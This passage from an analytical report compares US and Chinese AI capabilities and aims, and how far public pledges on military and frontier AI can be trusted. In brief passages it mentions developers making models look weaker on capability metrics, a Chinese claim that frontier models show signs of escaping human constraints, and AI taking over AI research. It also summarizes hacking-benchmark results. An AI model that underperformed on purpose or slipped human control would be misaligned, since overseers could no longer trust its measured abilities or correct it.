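1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − δ))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. In CAISI (2026), the agency's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, every additional 200 points on the scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by about three. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

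CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied about two months. The difference came from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44% and 78%. Developers can choose which results to report, and their models may have trained on questions like those in public tests. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because it committed to its list of tests in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores, though CAISI belongs to one of the competing countries. A different set of private tests could still shift the estimated gap by some months.

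In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on hacking tasks. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports these results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits that let an attacker run any code on the target | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 on average |
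| Average progress through a simulated attack on a company network | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on that network | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 for the best two |

The agencies estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking skill from a single benchmark, so the margin of error is wide. Results also depend on how long testers let a model work. AISI found that no model could complete the simulated network attack until it was allowed at least 30 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. A government that tested a rival's model with fewer tokens could easily underestimate it.

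Zhou gives Chinese readers a more flattering picture of the same model, which ranked fourth of 189 in an evaluation by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. Both accounts may be accurate, since Kimi K3 could be excellent at writing software and mediocre at breaking into it. But an official who saw only one account would have a poor idea of the gap.

The larger weakness of testing is that outsiders can test only the models they have access to. According to Jiqizhixin, Anthropic disclosed in December that its best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 on the company's own capability index. Internal models had scored 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. So in early December, outsiders still could not test a Claude model as strong as one Anthropic had in September, and they knew this only because Anthropic disclosed it.

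A developer could also make a model look weak on purpose. Kaplan warns that if governments or companies set limits on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, developers could make the figure look worse with almost no downside, since customers do not pay for it. Lowering a broad capability score would be harder, because the developer would have to degrade the product or lie about the results.

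### Reading aims from texts and budgets

Benchmarks can't measure a rival's aims, so analysts work from what its leaders, officials and companies write and fund. They need to ask how much authority the author has and whom the author is trying to persuade. The answers can support different conclusions about how far to trust a statement, since a president has the most authority but also the most reasons to speak for effect.

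In September 2026 President Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" for AI. According to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he added that America was far ahead of China and would stay ahead. Less than two months later he announced that he and President Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". A Chinese analyst could reasonably take either remark as the real policy. Remarks to reporters are good evidence of a leader's instincts but poor evidence of what the government has decided, because no ministry had to agree to them first.

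Chinese leaders' speeches are more formal, and analysts look in them for phrases that other authors repeat exactly. In July 2026 Xi called for ensuring that AI always remains under human control. Zhang (张, 2026), a provincial academic official, quotes the phrase in the People's Daily article *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* and builds an argument around it. When an official cites the leader in this way, the quoted phrase is policy, but the rest is interpretation and may be the official's own.

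The views of less senior people can still matter. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, from the Chinese AI newsletter logogram, argues that not all policy in China comes from Xi and that leading thinkers help shape it. Their comments may show where policy is heading before any official adopts their ideas. But many thinkers comment and few of their ideas become policy, so an analyst who looks back from a finished policy will always find someone who seemed to foresee it.

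Plans and budgets are usually better evidence than speeches, because officials have to carry them out. China's latest five-year plan, for example, promises to extend "AI+", a program to spread AI across the economy. Texts written for a country's own officials have a similar advantage, because a government that put false aims in its party journals to fool foreigners would also mislead the people it relies on to pursue its real ones.

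Analysts need to read military writing more cautiously, because an officer who writes that AI will decide future wars may be describing doctrine, arguing for a bigger budget or summarizing a foreign debate. Company statements, unlike party texts, tend to overstate ambition because they mostly address investors and recruits, who like it. Spending figures can be ambiguous too, since a large budget for data centers could serve either a plan to dominate rivals or a plan to automate tax offices.

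### A worked example: the Qiushi essay

On November 16, 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, posted an essay on the challenges of governing AI globally: Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*. One sentence attracted attention abroad. It warned that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", and that this could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet, according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*. (Some Chinese readers take the key term, 智能爆发, more loosely as a burst of intelligence.)

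There are several reasons to take the sentence seriously. The party uses *Qiushi* to tell its members how to think about policy, so the editors are unlikely to have printed a warning about human extinction by accident. Eleven days later, an excerpt on the journal's website, Qiushi's (求是网) *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), repeated the sentence word for word. The tone was also new for a party journal. In June, *Hongqi Wengao* had compared AI to any other tool of production and listed panic about machines replacing humans among the misconceptions that could lead to strategic misjudgment.

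The rest of the essay suggests less worry about human survival. Qing Yuan does not ask anyone to slow down, and wants governments to leave companies reasonable room to experiment. The essay criticizes unnamed countries for export controls and for forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. It proposes that countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, which would be an odd place to start if a government expected AI to threaten human survival soon. Qing Yuan repeats Xi's phrase about human control almost exactly, but does not attribute the sentence about survival to Xi or anyone else.

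The essay appeared three days before Xi met Trump, which suggests it was also meant for foreign readers. Its warning that no country can manage these risks alone supports China's case for a larger role in setting the rules. The warning may still be sincere, because a government can believe a claim that also serves its interests.

The concern was not new either. Sheehan (2024) had written two years earlier that AI safety was moving up Beijing's list of priorities, though competition with other countries still complicated it. In September 2026, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers were warning about. Zhang's article in the People's Daily, published two weeks after the *Qiushi* essay, mentioned loss of control only in a list of risks and did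 not refer to survival.

Suppose an analyst had put the chance that Beijing was about to place safety ahead of rapid development at 10%, and thought a sentence like the one in *Qiushi* had a 60% chance of appearing if that was true and a 20% chance if it was not. The essay should then raise the estimate to 25%. It is therefore only weak evidence that policy has changed, though it is decent evidence that Chinese officials may now discuss extinction openly. Stronger evidence of a policy change would be Xi using the same language, or a rule that burdened Chinese companies. One test may come soon, because the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Beijing would restrict this kind of project if it believed the sentence and meant to act on it.

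### Is China racing toward superintelligence?

American arguments for a faster AI program often assume that China is trying to build superintelligence first. AI Frontiers, for instance, assumes that China wants to win the race, just as the United States does. Other analysts think China mainly wants to use AI widely, in factories, hospitals and government offices. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* describes the two countries as following different strategies.

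Much of the official record supports the second view. The five-year plan emphasizes "AI+". Hongqi Wengao rejects what it calls the West's brute-force accumulation of computing power. It argues that competition is shifting from the size of models to their practical use, where China's millions of factories give it an advantage. DW similarly says Chinese companies have concentrated on open models built on "good enough" technology. The Horinger data center would be a small effort for a state betting everything on superintelligence.

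The companies give a different impression. Besides Zhipu's plan, jacquesthibs reports that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, "a very plain idea". Zhou describes an escalating contest over models, including Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Hongqi Wengao itself calls for China to move from following foreign breakthroughs to leading. AI Frontiers notes that the top Chinese labs present their ambitions as part of a national strategy to lead the world in AI by 2030, while the major American labs openly name superintelligence or human-level AI as their goal.

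Much of the evidence that China is aiming for wide use of AI has a second explanation. China cannot freely buy the best chips, so it would probably emphasize efficiency and practical uses whatever its leaders wanted. A small data center reflects what a country can build as well as what it prefers. Giving models away also has more than one explanation. A state that planned to dominate others with AI would be foolish to publish its best model, but a company that is behind can win customers that way while giving up little. The behavior of Chinese companies would be more revealing if they caught up or if chips became plentiful. If they then kept their best models secret and put most of their computing into AI self-improvement, the case that China is racing would be much stronger.

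Participants in the dispute also tend to treat China as one actor. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies have come to believe in human-level AI but not in superintelligence. If that is right, they may be racing toward a goal short of dominance, while the government cares more about productivity. That reading fits most of the public evidence at the end of 2026, though companies and officials could change their minds quickly if AI self-improvement worked.

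### How Chinese analysts read American aims

Chinese observers face the same problem in reverse and have to decide how far an American company speaks for Washington. An early case was AlphaGo, which beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and China's Ke Jie in 2017. Chinese military analysts linked its success to American capabilities in general, although DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory in London that built AlphaGo, had not built it for any army.

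This was a defensible judgment of capability. A government can draw on the talent and methods of companies under its jurisdiction, and a system that plans well in a complex game may hint at what machines could do in a military headquarters. It was much weaker as evidence of aims. Americans make a similar leap when they treat every Chinese model as a state project. AI Frontiers stresses that Chinese companies have close ties to the government and must assist it at any time, while logogram points out that officials in Beijing do not fully control them.

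More recent readings can draw on more evidence. Zhou argues that Washington treats AI as an important tool of national security and is abandoning its tradition of leaving companies alone. As evidence, Zhou cites Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's push for leading AI companies to discuss placing about 5% of their shares in a vehicle chosen by the government. Zhou also sees Stargate, the $500 billion data center project, as an attempt to consolidate America's lead. But Zhou also finds signs of deep contradictions over who controls AI. Foreign media had reported that American forces used generative AI to select targets in Iran, yet the Pentagon also labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

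China is also suspicious of American warnings about AI safety. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing dismissed some of them as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. Trump complained in September that people who wanted to slow AI were trying to stop American progress, so each government saw a slowdown as a way to help the other.

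### Sabotage triggered by capability

Because a rival's aims are hard to judge, some strategists would rather act on its capabilities alone. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, first with cyberattacks and later possibly with missiles. Knowing this, each state should hold back. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which a state retaliates after a nuclear attack, but a state following MAIM would strike before its rival had harmed anyone.

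The policy in effect sets intent to 1 in Singer's formula for threat. The attacker strikes if a rival is about to have superintelligence, even if the rival promises to use it kindly. The attacker must therefore be able to tell how close the rival is, and AI Frontiers argues that governments cannot do this reliably. Chips and data centers are poor guides to progress, as DeepSeek showed. A breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, and the work may be spread over many laboratories. Spying closely enough to judge a rival's progress would also look like an attempt to steal its secrets, which might provoke the conflict that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

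Mistakes are likely even with good intelligence. Suppose a state watches 20 large AI projects, one of which is a real bid for dominance. Suppose also that its analysts would recognize that project 90% of the time and wrongly raise the alarm over each of the others 10% of the time. On average, they would raise 0.9 true alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two-thirds of the alarms would be false. If they demanded more evidence, the false alarm rate for each harmless project might fall to 2% and the detection rate to 60%. About four alarms in ten would still be false, and the state would miss the real bid 40% of the time.

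In 2026, a rival's alarm could depend on which measure it watched. The evaluation group METR calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling roughly four to ten times faster since the start of the year, Jiqizhixin reports, but a broad capability index showed no similar acceleration. A rival watching only the loss might have concluded that it was time to strike. Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect gains from later training. OpenAI's o3 had a worse pretraining loss than GPT-4.5 (0.902 against 0.876) but scored 149 on Anthropic's index to GPT-4.5's 137.

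*Superintelligence Strategy* anticipates part of this objection. It calls on states to find ways to distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody attacks a data center that only serves consumers. It also predicts that cyber espionage will be fairly easy. In their defense of the strategy, discussed earlier, Hendrycks and Khoja identify the danger as AI systems taking over AI research, and they rely on the threat of sabotage to push governments toward verification.

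Watching for that process is better than counting chips because it excludes most commercial data centers. But the process takes place inside a company's computers, and the difference between AI that helps researchers and AI that replaces them is a matter of degree. Spies might see it, particularly if security at American labs is as lax as AI Frontiers says, but then China would see it much more clearly than the United States would. The appeal to verification is more convincing, although making it means granting much of the objection. If MAIM needs agreed inspection to work safely, it cannot replace the trust that inspection requires. A state that can only guess may still deter its rival, since the rival also has to guess what would provoke an attack. But each would be relying on the other not to raise a false alarm.

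### The two analyses compared

AI weakens the old argument for planning around capabilities, which was that forces change slowly while intentions can change overnight. The score of Anthropic's best released model rose from 169.9 in June 2026 to 179.4 by early December, while China's official line, development together with control, changed much less over two years. Data centers still take a long time to build, and a leader can still reverse course in a single speech, so assessments of both capabilities and intentions need updating.

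| | Capability | Aims |
|---|---|---|
| Object | What a country can do with AI now or soon | What its leaders and companies plan, or would choose, to do with AI |
| Evidence | Chips, power, training compute, test results, talent, procurement | Speeches, party journals, plans, budgets, military writing, company statements |
| Speed of change | Months for models, years for data centers | Official lines may last for years, but a leader can drop one in weeks |
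| Typical error | Judging models by the chips and money behind them, or testing only released models | Taking one voice for the whole state, or taking a constraint for a choice |
| Ease of deception | Hard for large sites and private tests, easy for unreleased models and developers' own figures | Easy in a single statement, harder across plans, budgets and instructions to officials |

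## The public record: pledges and red lines on military AI

The United States and China have made public promises about keeping people in charge of military AI. The value of these promises as evidence depends on exactly what each government promised, who would suffer if it broke its word, whether a rival could detect a breach, and what the government did afterward.

### The American directive

The oldest of these commitments is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It says that weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate. The directive does not ban autonomous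 weapons or require a person to approve every shot, though people often say it does one or the other. A commander who understood a weapon, chose where to send it and switched it on might satisfy the directive without seeing the target.

Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden missile attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for an urgent military need.

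An officer who ignored the directive could lose their career, but the Pentagon imposes that penalty and can rewrite the directive at any time. Congress has made it harder to change the directive quietly by requiring the Pentagon to tell the defense committees within 30 days of any change. The Pentagon must also report to Congress every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. A foreign government would learn of a breach only if somebody in Washington complained publicly.

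In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. This did not break the directive, which sets no limit on numbers. The directive's 2023 text was still in force in early 2026, when OpenAI quoted it in a public account of its Pentagon contract. The directive is fairly good evidence of how the Pentagon wants its staff to handle these weapons, because it is an instruction to them, but it doesn't settle how much the Pentagon will delegate to machines.

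### China's narrow ban

In April 2018, at United Nations talks in Geneva, Chinese diplomats said they wanted a short treaty banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The proposal would have left states free to develop and build them.

China's definition narrowed the offer much further. A working paper it submitted that month listed five basic characteristics of the weapons it had in mind:

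- They carry enough of a payload to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill and maim regardless of conditions and targets.
- They learn from their surroundings and may expand their abilities beyond what people expect.

Few armies would want a weapon that fits this description, since it would endanger its owner as much as the enemy. A drone that hunts tanks on its own but has an off switch would fall outside the definition. China would therefore give up almost nothing under such a treaty, and an aggressive state would be as willing to propose it as a peaceful one. A rival would also have hardly any breaches to detect.

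China's later conduct was consistent with this cautious reading. In 2022 it proposed dividing autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and again defined the unacceptable ones narrowly. In December 2023 it abstained when the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4 for a resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons. The United States supported that resolution, but in November 2025 it voted against a similar one.

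### The Political Declaration and the summits

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. They say they will review the legality of military AI, train the people who use it, test it, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Senior officials are supposed to oversee the uses with the most serious consequences. The declaration isn't legally binding and doesn't provide for inspections. Neither China nor Russia has endorsed it.

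The declaration's first version also said that states should keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. That would have covered the systems used to warn a president of an attack, as well as the launch order. The final version, from November 2023, left out this passage, which had been the declaration's most specific promise. The omission is weak evidence of a change in American intentions, because the United States had made the same commitment with Britain and France in 2022 and did not withdraw it.

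If the United States broke the declaration, the governments with the best claim to complain would be those that endorsed it, most of which are American allies or partners. If they are as lenient toward an ally as the respondents in Takei's experiment were, the United States would face little penalty for a breach.

A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague, also in February 2023. Each produced a non-binding document.

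| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Endorsed | Declined |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of 85 present | Declined | Declined |

The last two columns are limited evidence of national intentions. China declined to endorse the Seoul document, which stressed the importance of human control over nuclear weapons, but Xi affirmed that principle with President Biden two months later. Beijing evidently objected to something else, perhaps another passage or the forum itself. In 2026, delegates at A Coruña told Reuters that strained relations between Washington and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced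 a prisoner's dilemma, in which they want limits but fear falling behind rivals that ignore them.

Still, the American refusal is more informative than the Chinese one, because the United States had endorsed two similar documents and was now changing its policy. When a state stops making a promise that required almost nothing of it, it has probably come to care more about its freedom to act, or less about what the other signatories think.

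### Human control of nuclear use

Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments published the nuclear statement in their own accounts of the meeting, so neither could easily deny having made it.

The statement is short and covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A state could let AI interpret radar data, rank targets and recommend a response within minutes, and still comply as long as a person gave the order. Its rival would have almost no chance of detecting a breach, because nuclear command systems are among a state's most closely guarded secrets.

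Even so, the promise is believable, because no leader has much reason to hand that decision to a machine. For the same reason, it is easy to keep and is weak evidence of whether either state is aggressive. It is mainly useful for ruling out threats to let a computer launch nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz found some evidence that a nuclear threat is more frightening when a computer would carry it out, and a government that has promised human control would find it awkward to make such a threat.

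A month later, Congress strengthened the American side somewhat with a law making it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders. But the United States and China did not then work out together what the promise covered. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), the two countries last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, a year before Lima. China chose not to continue those talks, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan.

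### Shenzhen, November 2026

In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", which American officials shorten to SI. They then met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders.

EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, but said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts his approach with that of Xi, who asked for human control. The two approaches are easier to reconcile than this contrast suggests, because a president can reject rules made by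 many countries and still want an agreement with one country.

Trump's account of the bargain grew over the next day. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that on November 19 he said he and Xi had agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI. Russian state agency RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026) reports that at the White House on November 20 he said they had agreed to develop joint guardrails. Trump had gone from describing a shared opinion to describing a plan, but in neither remark did he specify what the guardrails would be.

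The only specific claim about weapons came from Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who spoke to CNBC on November 20. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three versions of the promise. Bessent first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and, in the same sentence, that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He later said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

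The first version would cover even a single drone choosing a target, while the third could allow a general to approve an invasion and leave every later decision to machines. The third would also permit fully autonomous attacks that neither side considered major. "Involved" is just as vague, because it might describe a person who approves each strike or one who watches a screen and could intervene. Bessent's job adds to the uncertainty because, as treasury secretary, he doesn't write the rules for weapons.

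Xinhua's official Chinese account of Xi's meeting with Trump, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), devotes one sentence of Xi's remarks to AI. Xi said that China and the United States should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account also lists "super intelligence", along with farm products and energy, among the fields in which Trump wanted more cooperation. It does not mention weapons, military decisions or guardrails.

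| Point | American officials | Xinhua's account |
|---|---|---|
| AI should stay under human control | Bessent reported a military version of this | Xi said it, without mentioning military use |
| Humans must be involved in major military actions | Bessent said both presidents had agreed | Not mentioned |
| The two countries will develop joint guardrails | Trump said he and Xi had agreed | Xi called for coordination on AI risks, and no joint plan appears |
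| The two countries will cooperate on "super intelligence" | Washington prefers this term | Attributed to Trump alone |
| The two countries will draw up an action plan for stable relations | Trump and Bessent did not present this as an AI commitment | Both sides agreed, and the account does not connect the plan with AI |

The last row matters because Xinhua indicates whether both sides agreed to something. It attributes the action plan to both countries but attributes the sentence on human control only to Xi. In 2024, by contrast, the Chinese account included the joint position on nuclear weapons.

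China's silence is therefore evidence, though not a denial. Suppose an analyst who had heard Bessent put the chance that Xi really accepted a rule on military AI at 70%. If Xi had accepted one, there might be an even chance that Xinhua would mention it, and if not, Xinhua would certainly leave it out. The silence then lowers the estimate to

0.7 × 0.5 / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1) = 54%

It would fall further if the analyst thought Beijing would have wanted to publicize such a rule. Xi may also have made a general remark about human control that Bessent took as a promise about weapons. If so, each side could later sincerely accuse the other of bad faith.

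Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Bessent said the understanding would survive the competition for AI supremacy, but in the same interview he called for American laboratories to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, and defended tighter limits on chips.

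On the same day, Trump and Xi met President Putin and issued a declaration on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association lists its main points, and AI isn't among them. The three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set out no steps toward one. Putin said afterward that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the leaders had exchanged their strategic intentions in person. Such exchanges call for some caution, since Chamberlain misjudged Hitler after meeting him.

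China has traditionally refused to enter arms control with the United States or Russia until they make deep cuts to their arsenals. The Arms Control Association points out that Xi's statement before the three-way meeting didn't repeat this condition. That omission may have been the most interesting signal on nuclear weapons. If Beijing has dropped the condition, talks that could cover AI in nuclear command would be easier to start. But one omission is thin evidence of that, and it has to be judged by the same standard as Xinhua's silence on military AI.

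### What the Pentagon did in 2026

American conduct earlier in the year makes Bessent's account harder to believe. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy in which he told the armed forces to adopt the technology much faster, with a goal of deploying the newest models within 30 days of public release. He also told staff to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI. The strategy provided for a board that could waive requirements not set by law. Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, not law, so a rival might wonder how long its reviews would survive.

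The strategy also called for AI contracts to allow any lawful use, and that demand led to a confrontation with Anthropic. The company wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a California court had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation.

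A Chinese analyst could learn more from this dispute than from Bessent's interview, because the US government wasn't trying to send Beijing a message, and its position led to lawsuits and lost access to a leading supplier. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said in February that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the limit on weapons that Anthropic asked for would have constrained the department little, and the government still fought to avoid it.

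The dispute mostly shows how much the government values its freedom to decide. Many governments, including governments with no plans for autonomous weapons, would refuse to let a contractor restrict military operations. A state can also, without contradicting itself, promise a rival something it won't promise a company. The refusal is good evidence that the Pentagon wants to keep the option, but only modest evidence that it intends to use it.

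### Strikes on Iran and drones in China

The war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, showed how American forces use AI in combat. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI system built by Palantir, helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

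A pace of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't by itself show whether people made the decisions or merely approved them. Planners can work in parallel and may have chosen many targets before the war. If each target needed ten minutes of one officer's attention, seven officers working around the clock could review them all.

China's deployments raise similar doubts. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had unveiled a military vehicle that uses DeepSeek's AI and can carry out combat-support tasks on its own. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed a single soldier supervising a swarm of more than 200 drones. If 200 of them found targets within the same ten minutes, the soldier would have three seconds for each. A person would be "involved" in that attack in some sense, so the attack might well satisfy Bessent's third version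 of the promise.

However, there is more public evidence about how the United States uses military AI than about how China does. American forces have used AI in a war, and journalists and courts can examine some of the results. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders can see its demonstrations and purchases but not how its forces would use AI in combat. This makes China look more restrained than the evidence can establish.

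### Why human control is hard to see

Outsiders can't see whether a person controls a weapon, because that depends on its software and on what its operators do. The same drone may wait for human approval in one mode and attack without it in another. Satellite images can show how many drones an army has, but not which mode they will use. An army could promise in peacetime to require approval, then switch modes within minutes.

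Combat gives a few clues about whether a country is keeping a promise to maintain human control of its weapons. If an enemy jams a drone's radio link and the drone still hits a moving target, software probably guided it at the end. But a person may have picked the target before the link failed, and many armies would count that as human control. These clues also come after a country has broken its promise, too late to do much to reassure others.

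An inspector could not tell from a record of approvals whether officers were checking the machine's recommendations, because an officer who approves every one without thinking can leave the same record as one who checks each carefully. The inspector would learn more from how long officers took and how often they overruled the machine. Armies have a legitimate reason to hide those figures, because an enemy that knew how long approval took could plan attacks that arrive before officers could approve a response.

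Even a model's supplier may not know what the model contributed to a military operation, and in that case a foreign intelligence service will struggle to find out. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, although Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Amodei said that a human makes the final decision.

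This secrecy also hurts honest governments. A state that keeps people in charge has no easy way to prove it, so a frightened rival may assume otherwise and automate its own forces to keep up. Technical checks might eventually help, but none of the pledges so far provides for any.

### What vague pledges can still do

Defenders of these pledges can reply that a pledge can be useful without proving good intentions. A nonbinding promise to keep humans in control is poor evidence that a state is peaceful, but it can still be informative and help the United States and China coordinate on avoiding accidents, even if they distrust each other. This is because neither wants a war that begins with a software error, and each would suffer if it misled the other about how its machines behave.

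A pledge also gives people something to cite. An American officer worried about a new weapon can point to the directive and ask for a review. A Chinese diplomat can quote Xi's sentence on human control when asking for talks about military AI, with less fear of seeming soft. Once leaders have repeated a phrase for years, dropping it is a warning, as the American refusal at A Coruña was.

The history of an older pledge suggests that the same words may or may not be followed by negotiations. Reagan and Gorbachev declared in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and they signed the INF Treaty two years later. Five nuclear powers, including Russia, repeated the sentence in January 2022, and the next month Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The leaders in Shenzhen then repeated it again. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, called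 that positive but told Reuters that "we need much more than rhetoric", The Korea Times reports.

By that standard, the understanding on military AI has value if officials use it. They could do so through the safety channel agreed in September, the promised nuclear dialogue and another meeting between Trump and Xi, which AsiaOne reports is due at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Both governments could usefully start by publishing the same sentence in English and Chinese, as they did on nuclear weapons in 2024, and then try to agree on which military actions count as major.

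## The public record: American and Chinese signals on frontier AI

The United States and China have also discussed frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which private companies build. Outsiders have more evidence here than they do with military AI. The two governments have published parallel texts of one agreement, and both restricted trade in AI while the talks continued.

### Geneva, May 2024

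American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to start them. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese side. The two sides issued no joint statement. The White House said afterward that it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China's foreign ministry said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance.

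Agreeing to meet revealed little, because a government with hostile plans would also want to hear what worries its rival. The complaints were slightly more informative. Beijing used part of the single day set aside to discuss a new technology to raise export controls, which suggests that it cared about access to chips at least as much as about accidents. But both governments' accounts were meant for the public, and each had reason to publicize its grievances.

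The two sides announced no second round of talks before Biden left office. The nuclear statement in Lima came six months after the Geneva talks, which may have helped lead to it, though neither government has shown that they did.

### Two action plans, two audiences

In July 2025 the American and Chinese governments published rival AI plans three days apart. The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, subtitled *Winning the Race*, gave federal agencies more than 90 tasks intended to speed up the building of data centers, sell American AI to allies, enforce chip controls more strictly and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, released at a conference in Shanghai, called for cooperation through the United Nations, shared technology and help for developing countries. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a new world organization for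 AI cooperation.

The American plan was written to direct officials and China's governance plan to invite other countries to join in, so reading them side by side makes the United States look like a competitor and China like a partner. China's instructions to its officials are in documents such as the "AI+" program, which is about Chinese industry. A fair comparison would set that program beside the American plan, and China's governance plan beside American speeches at the United Nations.

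Instructions to officials are usually better evidence of intent than invitations, but a president can overrule them. Less than five months after the plan called for stricter chip controls, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip that earlier rules had kept out of the country. A Chinese analyst who had relied on the plan would have expected tighter controls.

### How the September agreement came about

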